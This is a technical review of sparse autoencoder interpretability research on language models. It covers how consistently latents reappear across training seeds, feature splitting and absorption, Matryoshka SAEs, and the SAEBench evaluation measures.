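The order of latents in an SAE is arbitrary, so latent 500 in one SAE has no special relation to latent 500 in another. To compare two SAEs, researchers must first pair their latents, usually by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent in the first SAE with the most similar one in the second, so several latents can share a partner. One-to-one matching gives every latent a different partner and maximizes the total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds this pairing.

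Most studies count a pair as the same latent if its cosine is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. This threshold is far above chance, since two random directions in a space with 768 dimensions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, checked the threshold by rotating one of two dictionaries at random, which keeps the angles within that dictionary but destroys any correspondence with the other one. After the rotation, no pair reached 0.7.

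On real SAEs the two matching rules usually agree, but studies also differ in what they count. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, call a latent shared only if matching by encoder row and matching by decoder direction give the same partner, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report the average cosine over all matched pairs. This average can differ from the share of latents that pass a threshold. If half the pairs have a cosine of 1 and the other half 0.6, the average is 0.8, but only half of them pass the 0.7 threshold. In Lim and colleagues' SAEs for Pythia-70M, the average best cosine was 0.79, while 64% of latents had a match in both of the other seeds. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) sensibly reports an average, the share of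 latents above 0.7 and the stricter count of Paulo and Belrose.

Most of these studies also train every SAE on the same data in the same order and change only the starting weights. Lim and colleagues point out that a shared order probably makes the SAEs easier to match, so the usual figures may overstate how well SAEs trained independently by two groups would match. Similarities within Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, are even weaker evidence that features are stable across seeds, because the company used the same seed for every SAE.

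### How many latents two seeds share

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, using the first 8 billion tokens of the model's training data. The two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. For Meta's larger Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared only 30%. Both figures come from SAEs trained on the output of a feedforward block, one of the components that add to the residual stream. Overlap was lower on the residual stream itself in two of the three smaller models where Paulo and Belrose compared the two locations.

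The similarities formed two groups. Many latents had a partner pointing in nearly the same direction, while others, which the paper calls orphans, had only a poor match. The cutoff behind the 42% therefore does not split a single broad group.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. About 35% of the latents in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of turning up in each new SAE, independently of the others, the share missing from all eight would be

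0.58⁸ ≈ 1.3%

The real share is far higher, so latents must differ greatly in how likely they are to reappear. The number of latents found in only one SAE fell slowly as the researchers added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the data better than one that falls to zero. Nine seeds are too few to predict what would happen with hundreds, but training a handful of SAEs clearly does not find everything that SAEs can find.

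The overlap depended on the settings:

- Wider SAEs shared a smaller fraction of their latents.
- Raising k in a TopK SAE also reduced the overlap.
- Longer training increased it.
- SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, including Gated ones, had more latents in common than TopK SAEs.

An orphan latent can still be easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose's automated scoring gave 0.91 out of 1 to a latent in one SAE that fired on articles and other common words in formal and legal language. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.27 with it and fired on punctuation and short connecting words. The researchers chose this pair for its contrast. Latents found in more SAEs scored higher on average, but a significant fraction of those found in only one SAE also had high scores. Someone who trains a single SAE will probably miss some interpretable latents that another seed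 would have found.

### What separates stable latents from unstable ones

Comparing two SAEs shows only whether a latent in one has a match in the other. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared 96 TopK SAEs trained on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, so each latent had 95 chances to reappear. Each SAE had 16,384 latents and a k of 64. The researchers matched latents by nearest neighbour, using only decoder directions and a threshold of 0.7. When they checked the results with one-to-one matching, they got almost the same set of matched latents.

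On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. This is also the average share of latents in one SAE that have a match in another, so it is roughly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%. The model, the width, the place in the model and the rule for counting a match all differ, so we can't tell which of them explains the much higher figure.

Most latents reappeared in nearly all the other SAEs or in nearly none. The researchers call a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. In their comparison of designs, 52% of the latents at these settings were stable and 10% were unstable.

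Unstable latents fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Typical explanations of what unstable latents respond to mention strings of letters, such as words starting with "Tro", while those for stable latents mention the phrase "no longer" or reflexive pronouns. Among latents with reasonably accurate explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%. GPT-5 could tell the two kinds apart from the explanations alone with 88% accuracy on 100 examples.

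Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much stable and unstable latents matter by setting the activations of some of each to zero. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones because unstable latents fire less often. Removing the unstable latents barely lowered the explained variance and only modestly harmed the language model's predictions, while removing the stable ones did much more damage on both measures. This is good evidence that the typical unstable latent contributes little. But both measures are averages over ordinary text, so a latent that matters a great deal in a few unusual texts would hardly affect them.

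The researchers also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Many latents still got high scores for their explanations, much as Bricken and colleagues had found with their scrambled transformer, but hardly any were stable across seeds. Seed stability is therefore well worth measuring in practice, because it reveals a failure that automated explanation scores don't.

Longer training reduces the share of unstable latents only up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share fell and then levelled off at about 8%.

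### The same plane with different directions

A latent can fail to reappear even though the second SAE represents the same part of the activation space. Suppose two SAEs each use two latents for the same plane. The first has the directions a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0, 1). The second has the same perpendicular pair rotated by 60 degrees, which gives b₁ = (0.5, 0.866) and b₂ = (−0.866, 0.5). The cosines are:

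| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.5 | −0.866 |
| a₂ | 0.866 | 0.5 |

One-to-one matching pairs a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂, because those cosines total 1, while swapping the partners gives a total of 0. Both cosines are 0.5, so this method counts neither latent as shared. Nearest-neighbour matching gives a₁ a cosine of 0.5 and a₂ a cosine of 0.866, so it counts only a₂ as shared. Some measures, including those of Song and colleagues and *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, ignore the sign of the cosine, which gives both latents a match at 0.866. This overstates the overlap, because activations can't be negative and two latents with nearly opposite directions respond to nearly opposite inputs.

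Two SAEs can span the same plane with different pairs of feature directions. Suppose the first reproduces the vector (1, 2) exactly with activations of 1 and 2, and the second does so with 2.23 and 0.13. TopK training with k = 2 favors neither pair for this vector. An L1 penalty favors the second, because its activations add up to 2.37 rather than 3. TopK with k = 1 also favors the second, because its squared error is about 0.02, while the first can only return (0, 2), with a squared error of 1.

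This could explain two of the patterns in the experiments. The L1 penalty differs between pairs that reconstruct equally well, so it should push SAEs with different seeds towards the same directions. A small k has a similar effect because it leaves fewer ways to combine latents. The example is simplified, though. Activations can't be negative, so each pair reaches only a quarter of the plane, and a real SAE would need more latents to cover the rest.

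Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of such rotations in real SAEs. They measured how many dimensions the directions of the unstable latents spread over, using effective rank, a count that gives less weight to dimensions the directions barely use. Unstable latents spread over the equivalent of about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable latents. The main dimensions for one SAE's unstable latents also accounted well for the unstable latents in other SAEs. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from one SAE's decoder directions worked almost as well on another SAE. So individual unstable latents change with the seed but stay in much the same region, though that region is large and much less tidy than a plane.

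Gerasimov and colleagues then built artificial data in 32 dimensions from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. TopK SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed. Latents for the 20 directions in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs learned similar subspaces for them. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable latents, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't prove the mechanism produces all of those in GPT-2.

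The threshold of 0.7 could also be too low, since a latent in a crowded region might pass by matching a nearby but unrelated direction. Lim and colleagues tested this by checking whether matched latents fire on the same tokens. The activations of matched pairs had a median correlation of 0.90, while those of the second-best matches had almost none. Lim and colleagues use this result to argue against explaining stability by shared subspaces. The result shows that the matches are genuine, but the latents without a match could still be different choices of direction within a shared subspace.

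### From unstable latents to true features

Many researchers hope that an SAE can list the features a model really uses. Instability seems to rule this out, by an argument with three premises:

1. A language model has one set of true features, each with its own direction.
2. A successful SAE learns exactly those directions.
3. SAEs that differ only in their seeds learn different directions.

The first two premises imply that any two successful SAEs have the same latents. The third is that SAEs trained with different seeds have different latents, so when two SAEs differ, at least one has failed. We have no reason to favor one seed over another, so we can't trust either SAE to give a complete list of features.

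Premise 1 may be false. If the model represents something with a whole plane and no preferred directions within it, then a₁ and a₂ are no more correct than b₁ and b₂. Describing the plane with separate directions would then be a mistake whatever the seed. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is best seen as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations. This view fits their results well, but the results alone don't show whether the model has no unique set of features or has one that SAEs fail to find.

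Premise 2 is too strong if the model has many more features than the SAE has latents. Two SAEs might then learn different true features, and each would be incomplete but otherwise correct. This view fits the findings that many orphan latents are interpretable and that unstable latents tend to fire rarely. If having too few latents were the main problem, one might expect wider SAEs to agree more, but Paulo and Belrose found that they agreed less. Gerasimov and colleagues got mixed results. Making the SAE four times as wide cut the share of unstable latents from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. Wider SAEs also learn rarer features and need more training, so these comparisons don't settle whether too few latents is the main problem.

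Song and colleagues dispute premise 3. They report an average matched cosine of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language model activations, and argue that SAEs trained with different seeds can agree, given the right design and enough training. They also offer a theoretical reason. A theorem guarantees that any two dictionaries that fit the data are the same, except for the order and scale of their directions, if reconstruction is perfect, no two different combinations of k latents produce the same vector, and the data include a suitable range of combinations.

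Real SAEs don't meet these conditions. Their reconstructions are never perfect, and the theorem's guarantee for n latents uses

k × C(n, k)²

data vectors, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from n. With 32,768 latents and k = 64, this is more than 10⁴⁰⁰. Fewer vectors may be enough in practice. In Song and colleagues' own test, with 16 known features in 8 dimensions, TopK SAEs matched the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97 after seeing far fewer vectors than the theorem uses. But the researchers gave the SAE the right number of latents and the right k, which nobody knows for a language model.

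Song and colleagues also found TopK SAEs more consistent than L1 SAEs, the reverse of what Paulo and Belrose found. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) notes that Paulo and Belrose have suggested different numbers of dead latents as a partial explanation. This is plausible because a dead latent may stay close to its random starting direction and so have no match in another SAE. Lim and colleagues saw a large effect of dead latents with k = 256 on Pythia-70M, where 69% of latents were dead. Only 3% of all latents were stable, compared with 16% of those that fired. Dead latents don't fully explain the low stability, because 16% is still far below the 64% they found at k = 64. Pythia-70M's residual stream has only 512 dimensions, so with 256 latents active on every token, there must be many ways to reconstruct it.

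Variation across seeds is good evidence against treating one SAE as a complete and unique list of features. It is a much weaker reason to doubt individual latents, since about half of those in the GPT-2 study reappeared with almost every seed.

Stability across seeds also doesn't prove that a latent is a true feature. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, trained pairs of SAEs on artificial data with 512 known features. The more similar a latent was across the two SAEs, the more closely it tended to match a true feature, with a correlation of 0.625. But each SAE also had a small cluster of latents that closely resembled latents in the other SAE but no true feature. SAEs trained from different seeds can learn the same wrong latents if those latents lower the training loss. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy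 models show how this could happen. When L0 was too low, latents that mixed features reconstructed the data more accurately than correct ones.

### Making dictionaries agree

Starting two SAEs from the same weights is the easiest way to make them agree, but we then learn almost nothing from their agreement. The same problem affects the best-known proposal for more stable dictionaries. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) require every decoder direction to be a weighted average of real data points, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. In practice, these points are usually the centres of clusters in the activations. Anchoring the dictionary to the data is meant to reduce the effect of chance. They developed the method for vision models and reported more stable dictionaries.

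Brzozowski and Chung found that every run in these experiments had started from the same cluster centres, so the dictionaries were identical before training. They tested the method on Pythia-160M and a vision model. The table gives the Pythia results. The distance between two runs is one minus the average matched cosine.

| SAE | Start | Distance between runs | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
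| TopK | random | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal | shared cluster centres | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| TopK | shared cluster centres | 0.112 | 91.4% |

An ordinary TopK SAE with the shared start was more stable than the archetypal one and explained much more of the variance. In a separate experiment with different random starts, the distance between runs fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens for archetypal SAEs, and to 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs. Anchoring therefore seems to slow agreement between runs, at least on one layer of one small language model with untuned settings. Gerasimov and colleagues also failed to get competitive reconstructions from archetypal SAEs on text.

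Brzozowski and Chung noticed a second problem with measuring the stability of such dictionaries. If all activations share a large average vector, the cluster centres point in roughly the same direction. On Pythia-160M, the cosine between two centres averaged 0.36, but fell to almost zero when they subtracted the mean activation. Without this correction, two dictionaries can look similar just because the vectors in both are close to the average.

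Changing the SAE's design has more predictable costs. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs on layer 7 of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents.

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
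| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

L1 SAEs are by far the most stable but reconstruct activations worst. Their poor reconstruction probably comes partly from shrinkage and the simple encoder rather than the dictionary, so their feature directions may be better than the explained variance suggests. JumpReLU looks like a good compromise. With an L0 of 93, it explains as much variance as TopK does with an L0 of 80, and it has a third as many unstable latents.

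HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of k at once. It has fewer than a third as many unstable latents as TopK at the same L0, but explains 1.6 percentage points less variance. Gerasimov and colleagues describe a related 2025 method by Sophie Wang and colleagues, which puts the latents in a fixed order and trains the first few, then the first several, and so on, to reconstruct the activation without the rest. If the first direction in a plane has to do as well as possible by itself, the pair can no longer rotate freely. The fixed order would not achieve much without this training, since matching already ignores order. Reconstruction is likely to be worse, as with HierarchicalTopK, because the early latents have to work without the later ones.

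Other methods combine several SAEs. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) describes a simple version that averages the reconstructions of SAEs trained from different starting weights. Averaging reduces the part of the error that depends on the seed. But averaging eight SAEs amounts to using one SAE with eight times as many latents in total and eight times as many active on each token. It also keeps all the unstable latents.

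Gerasimov and colleagues instead pool the latents from several SAEs, remove near-duplicates and keep the 16,384 that reappear most often. They initialize a new SAE with these latents and train it on only about 2 million tokens. The result had nearly the same explained variance as an ordinary SAE and far fewer unstable latents. It did slightly better on two SAEBench scores and slightly worse on two others. The main drawback is having to train all the source SAEs first. The brief training also made some of the latents less stable, which suggests that less reproducible directions are somewhat useful for reconstruction.

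Marks and colleagues train two or more SAEs at once and encourage them to agree by adding a penalty that grows as their decoder directions become less similar. They also restart any SAE that has too many inactive latents early in training. On artificial data, the SAEs recovered more of the true features, and on GPT-2 small the method lowered the reconstruction loss by up to 21%. The GPT-2 runs used only 2 million tokens, though, so that reduction may not hold for fully trained SAEs. On the artificial data, nearly all of the improvement in reconstruction came from the restarts, and adding the penalty changed the final loss by just 2.4%. Because the training rewards agreement, researchers can't use that agreement as independent evidence that a latent is real.

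In *Aligned Training* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung require the dot product of each latent's encoder row and decoder direction to be exactly 1, so adding a latent's decoder direction to the input raises its pre-activation by 1. They report better reconstruction, fewer dead latents and more agreement between seeds, with no new hyperparameters. If other groups confirm these results, this would be the remedy with the fewest drawbacks, because it needs neither extra SAEs nor a worse reconstruction.

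Researchers who can train only one SAE may be able to tell which of its latents are stable. Lim and colleagues trained a simple classifier on six properties of each latent, such as how often and how strongly it fires. Given one stable and one unstable latent, the classifier ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% when it used only firing frequency. The best single predictor was how close a latent's decoder direction is to its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Latents in crowded regions were more stable than isolated ones, which surprised the researchers. A classifier trained on Pythia-70M worked almost as well on two larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 small, it ranked pairs correctly 77% of the time after the researchers rescaled the six properties to fit the new model, but did worse than chance without rescaling.

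## Features that split or absorb one another, and scores that do not show it

Even if an SAE's latents reappear with every seed, they may not match the model's features one for one. Several latents may split one feature between them, or a latent that seems to represent a feature may not activate on some tokens where that feature is present. The usual scores don't show either problem, and some improve as the problem gets worse.

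### Splitting

Feature splitting happens when a wider SAE has several specific latents where a narrower one had a single general latent. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, that became three in a larger SAE, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B with one latent for tokens that start with a capital L and another for tokens that start with a lowercase l. Splitting of this kind does little harm, because a researcher who wants "starts with L" can use both latents together, and the distinction is helpful for some purposes.

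Features may keep splitting as an SAE gets wider, with no natural stopping point. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained SAEs on points around a circle, a simple case of a feature that varies continuously. With 4, 8 or 24 latents, each latent fired on its own arc, and the arcs got shorter as the SAE got wider. A circle has no natural division into arcs, so there was no correct number of pieces for these SAEs to find.

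### How "lion" absorbs "starts with L"

In feature absorption, the general latent remains but stops firing in particular cases, where a more specific latent represents the general feature as well as its own. Suppose a language model represents "starts with L" as the direction (1, 0) and "lion" as the direction (0, 1). "Lion" starts with L, so the activation is (1, 0) on "lamp" and (1, 1) on "lion". There are two ways for an SAE with two latents to reconstruct both tokens perfectly.

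| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder direction of the "starts with L" latent | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Decoder direction of the "lion" latent | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Active on "lamp" | "starts with L" | "starts with L" |
| Active on "lion" | both | "lion" only |
| L1 sum on "lion" | 2 | 1.41 |
| Squared error on either token | 0 | 0 |

Absorption reduces the number of active latents by one on every "lion" token without reducing accuracy. The SAE only has to change the general latent's encoder row from (1, 0) to (1, −1), which leaves the latent's raw value at 1 on "lamp" but lowers it to 1 − 1 = 0 on "lion".

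Chanin and colleagues prove that training can move towards this solution gradually. Let δ be the share of "starts with L" that the "lion" latent has absorbed, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). On "lion", the general latent activates at 1 − δ and the specific one at 1. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, and the L1 sum is 2 − δ, so the penalty falls as δ rises.

Their proof lets the decoder direction for "lion" grow longer as it absorbs more, without charging for the length. With a penalty that includes decoder length, as in Anthropic's 2024 recipe, the sum becomes

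(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

This also falls throughout, from 2 to 1.41, so closing the decoder loophole weakens the incentive to absorb but doesn't remove it. A penalty on L0 falls only when absorption is complete, because the general latent counts as active however weakly it fires. In a TopK SAE, complete absorption frees one of the k places for another latent.

To test whether training finds this solution, Chanin and colleagues built artificial data from four perpendicular features and trained L1 SAEs with four latents. When the features were independent, the SAE learned all four exactly. They then made one feature, present in 5% of the data, appear only with another, present in 25%. The SAE learned the absorbing solution for that pair and still learned the other two correctly. It had one latent per feature, so a shortage of latents can't explain the absorption.

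Absorption can happen even when the specific feature sometimes appears without the general one. When it did so in 5% of cases, the general latent still fired on tokens with both features, but at 0.67 instead of 1. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption, and they also saw it when the general feature's strength varied from token to token.

Absorption is more troublesome than splitting because it is hard to see. Researchers usually judge a latent by the texts on which it fires most strongly. For the "starts with L" latent, those texts would all contain words that start with L, and they would not show that the latent fails to fire on "lion". Someone who used a latent with similar gaps to detect deception could miss whole categories of it without knowing.

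### The spelling test

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real SAEs by studying how a model represents words' first letters, since the right answer is known for every token. They prompted Gemma 2 2B with a few words and their first letters, followed by a new word whose first letter it had to give, and recorded the residual stream at the new word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the whole activation vector, and compared it with the best-matching latent in each Gemma Scope SAE.

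No SAE's latents performed as well as the probes. When L0 was low, the latents tended to fire on the right tokens but missed many of them. SAEs with a high L0 had latents that missed fewer tokens but fired on more wrong tokens.

One latent at layer 3 seemed to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines how often its detections are right with how many cases it finds, was 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. But it didn't fire on "short", although a probe classified that token correctly and the model could spell it. A latent for variants of "short" fired instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream.

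The researchers then set the "short" latent to zero, which greatly reduced the model's preference for S over other letters. When they first removed the probe's direction from the latent's decoder direction, zeroing the latent had no significant effect. This is strong evidence that the model was getting the first letter from the "short" latent, at least on this token.

To measure absorption across many SAEs, they used the following procedure for each letter:

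1. Find the main latents for the letter, adding another as long as it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This allows for ordinary splitting.
2. Find the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires.
3. Estimate how much each remaining latent contributes to the model's correct answer on those tokens.
4. Count a token as absorbed if the latent with the largest contribution is well ahead of the next one and its decoder direction points at least slightly along the probe's.

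The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number the probe gets right. It rose with width and fell with L0, so it was highest in the widest and sparsest SAEs. Absorption appeared in every SAE the researchers tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs they trained on small Llama and Qwen models.

The rate is probably an underestimate, because it ignores partial absorption and cases where several latents share the general feature. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, by which point the model has already copied the first letter to the position where it will answer. The cut-offs came from inspecting examples by hand. The larger limitation is that all this evidence concerns spelling. The argument about the loss applies to any hierarchy, such as lions and animals, but the rate for first letters doesn't measure how common absorption is elsewhere.

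### SAE latents as units of analysis

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a wide enough SAE would arrive at the model's basic features, as one might hope if wider SAEs only split latents more finely. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit can be broken down further). Seed dependence already counts against uniqueness, and their experiments test completeness and atomicity.

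"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether a narrow SAE is complete by adding latents from a wider SAE to it one at a time, a method the paper calls stitching. If the reconstruction improves, the new latent carries information that the narrower SAE lacked. If it gets worse, both SAEs already represented the same information and the stitched SAE counts it twice, so the researchers swap the overlapping latents instead of adding the new one. Testing every combination would take too much compute, so they sort latents into these two groups by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, with a cut-off of 0.7 for GPT-2 small.

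Of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE half as wide. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterpart had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. The narrower SAE's error was 0.59 higher where this latent was active than elsewhere, while the wider SAE's error was 0.29 higher. The researchers could move step by step from an SAE with 768 latents to one with 12,288 by adding the new latents and swapping the overlapping ones, and reconstruction improved on average throughout. Narrow SAEs therefore leave out some features completely and represent others coarsely.

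Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-SAE reconstructs each of the 49,152 decoder directions from about 4 of its own 2,304 directions. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width.

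In absorption, a general latent no longer fires on a specific word, and the direction for that word includes the general feature. This would explain why the Einstein latent contains "starts with E".

The meta-SAE has the same weaknesses as any other SAE, though. It explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and its own latents may be mixtures too. The experiment is good evidence that many latents are not atomic, but it doesn't show that the language model represents Einstein using the particular parts the meta-SAE found. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task.

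Their paper describes a third distortion, feature composition, which doesn't require a hierarchy. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes independently. An SAE with six latents can have one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The wider SAE is sparser and just as accurate, but it has no latent for "blue".

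The difference in the number of latents grows with the number of properties. To describe objects with ten independent properties of ten values each, an SAE needs either 100 latents with ten active at a time or 10 billion latents with one active at a time. The extreme case is an SAE with a separate latent for every possible activation, which Gao and colleagues describe in a thought experiment. Splitting, absorption and composition all move an SAE slightly toward that extreme, and they already occur in SAEs of ordinary size.

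### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, change the loss so that general latents have to keep working. They named the design after Russian nesting dolls because it trains several dictionaries at once, each one inside the next. In their main SAE the smallest dictionary consists of the first 2,048 latents, the next of the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The loss is the sum of the squared errors when each dictionary reconstructs the activation by itself:

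loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₅‖²

where x̂₁ uses only the first 2,048 latents and x̂₅ uses all of them. There is also a small extra term to prevent dead latents. The number of active latents is set by BatchTopK.

In the earlier example, suppose that "starts with L" belongs to the smallest dictionary and "lion" to a larger one. The smallest dictionary must reconstruct (1, 1) on "lion" without the "lion" latent. The squared error is 1 if the "starts with L" latent fires and 2 if it does not. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the loss on every "lion" token, whereas it added nothing in an ordinary SAE.

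The nested loss may cause latents in the smallest dictionary to mix in features that often accompany their own. This dictionary has too few latents for all the features, so the mixing can lower its error, much as it does when L0 is too low. If a fifth of the tokens that start with L were "lion", the best single direction for the smallest dictionary would be about (0.97, 0.23) instead of (1, 0). The larger dictionaries counteract this, because this direction makes "lamp" harder to reconstruct. On artificial data with a hierarchy of 20 features, Bussmann and colleagues found that the Matryoshka SAE recovered the true directions with only small overlaps, while an ordinary SAE showed clear absorption.

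They also compared SAEs of different widths on a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as Lily. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a latent for "Lily" and a general female-words latent that still fired on it.

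The table gives results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Average latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

The loss of two percentage points of explained variance is small compared with such a large drop in absorption. Both designs damaged the model's predictions about equally at higher L0, and their latents received about the same automated interpretability scores. Training with five nested dictionaries took about 50% longer.

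The trade-off depends on how strongly the loss favours the small dictionaries. When the researchers gave each dictionary a weight based on the number of latents it added, the SAE damaged the model's predictions less but absorption increased. Using three dictionaries instead of five had a similar effect. Using ten reduced absorption slightly further but made loss recovered and interpretability much worse.

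On a model trained only on chess, Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as other designs at a low L0 and slightly worse at a high one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting keeps early latents general but doesn't guarantee that the same useful latents will appear in another training run or at another L0.

### Eight measures for 200 SAEs

If we had judged the designs in the table above by explained variance alone, we would have favoured BatchTopK. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compares designs using eight measures of properties that SAE users care about.

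| Measure | What an SAE needs for a good score |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | The language model still predicts text well with the SAE inserted |
| Automated interpretability | A language model can tell from a description of a latent which passages activate it |
| Sparse probing | One latent, or a few, can classify texts by a known property such as topic or sentiment |
| Feature absorption | The main latents for a first letter account for that letter wherever it occurs |
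| Unlearning | Suppressing some latents removes dangerous biology knowledge but spares other subjects |
| RAVEL | Changing some latents changes one fact about an entity, such as a city's country, but not others, such as its language |
| Spurious correlation removal | Deleting a few latents stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant property |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Deleting the latents for one category harms only the classifier for that category |

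For spurious correlation removal, the researchers train a classifier on biased data, such as biographies in which profession and gender always go together. They then set the latents most closely related to gender to zero, usually 20 of them, and measure how well the classifier identifies professions. If those latents contain most of the information about gender, the classifier has to use the profession instead. This is a stricter test than steering the model with one or two latents, which can succeed even if the SAE has spread the concept over many other latents.

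Unlike the original version, the absorption measure does not depend on the latent's effect on the model's answer, so it works at every layer. It also includes partial absorption and cases with several absorbing latents. However, it no longer tests whether the model uses what the absorbing latent adds.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 2B and one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 500 million tokens in the same order for each SAE. The SAEs had widths from about 4,000 to 65,000 and L0 from 20 to about 1,000. They covered seven designs: L1 with ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and p-annealing, which gradually changes the sparsity penalty during training.

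At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK recovered the most loss, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and L1. The order changed on other measures. Matryoshka SAEs were fifth on loss recovered but did best on five of the eight measures, including absorption and spurious correlation removal, where they led by 30% to 40%. P-annealing did worse than Gated on loss recovered but consistently better on absorption. L1 SAEs, the weakest design overall, did best on probing with a single latent when L0 was above 200.

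So a design that reconstructs better at a given L0 isn't reliably better on other measures. The comparison still has some value, because L1 SAEs reconstructed worst and also scored worst on four other measures.

Wider SAEs generally scored better on loss recovered and automated interpretability, but absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. Matryoshka generally got better at removing spurious correlations as width increased, while most other designs got worse. This decline persisted when the researchers deleted more than 20 latents, so it isn't explained by 20 latents being a smaller fraction of a wider SAE.

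Some of the decline could come from undertraining, since wider SAEs need more training tokens and these all had the same number. But undertraining seems unlikely to be the main cause, because SAEs with about 16,000 latents had reached most of their final scores after 50 million tokens, and Matryoshka SAEs trained on the same data mostly didn't show the decline.

No single L0 was best on every measure. A low L0 often made latents easier to interpret, while a high one reduced absorption and improved reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise. They advise against combining the eight measures into one score, since the weights would be arbitrary.

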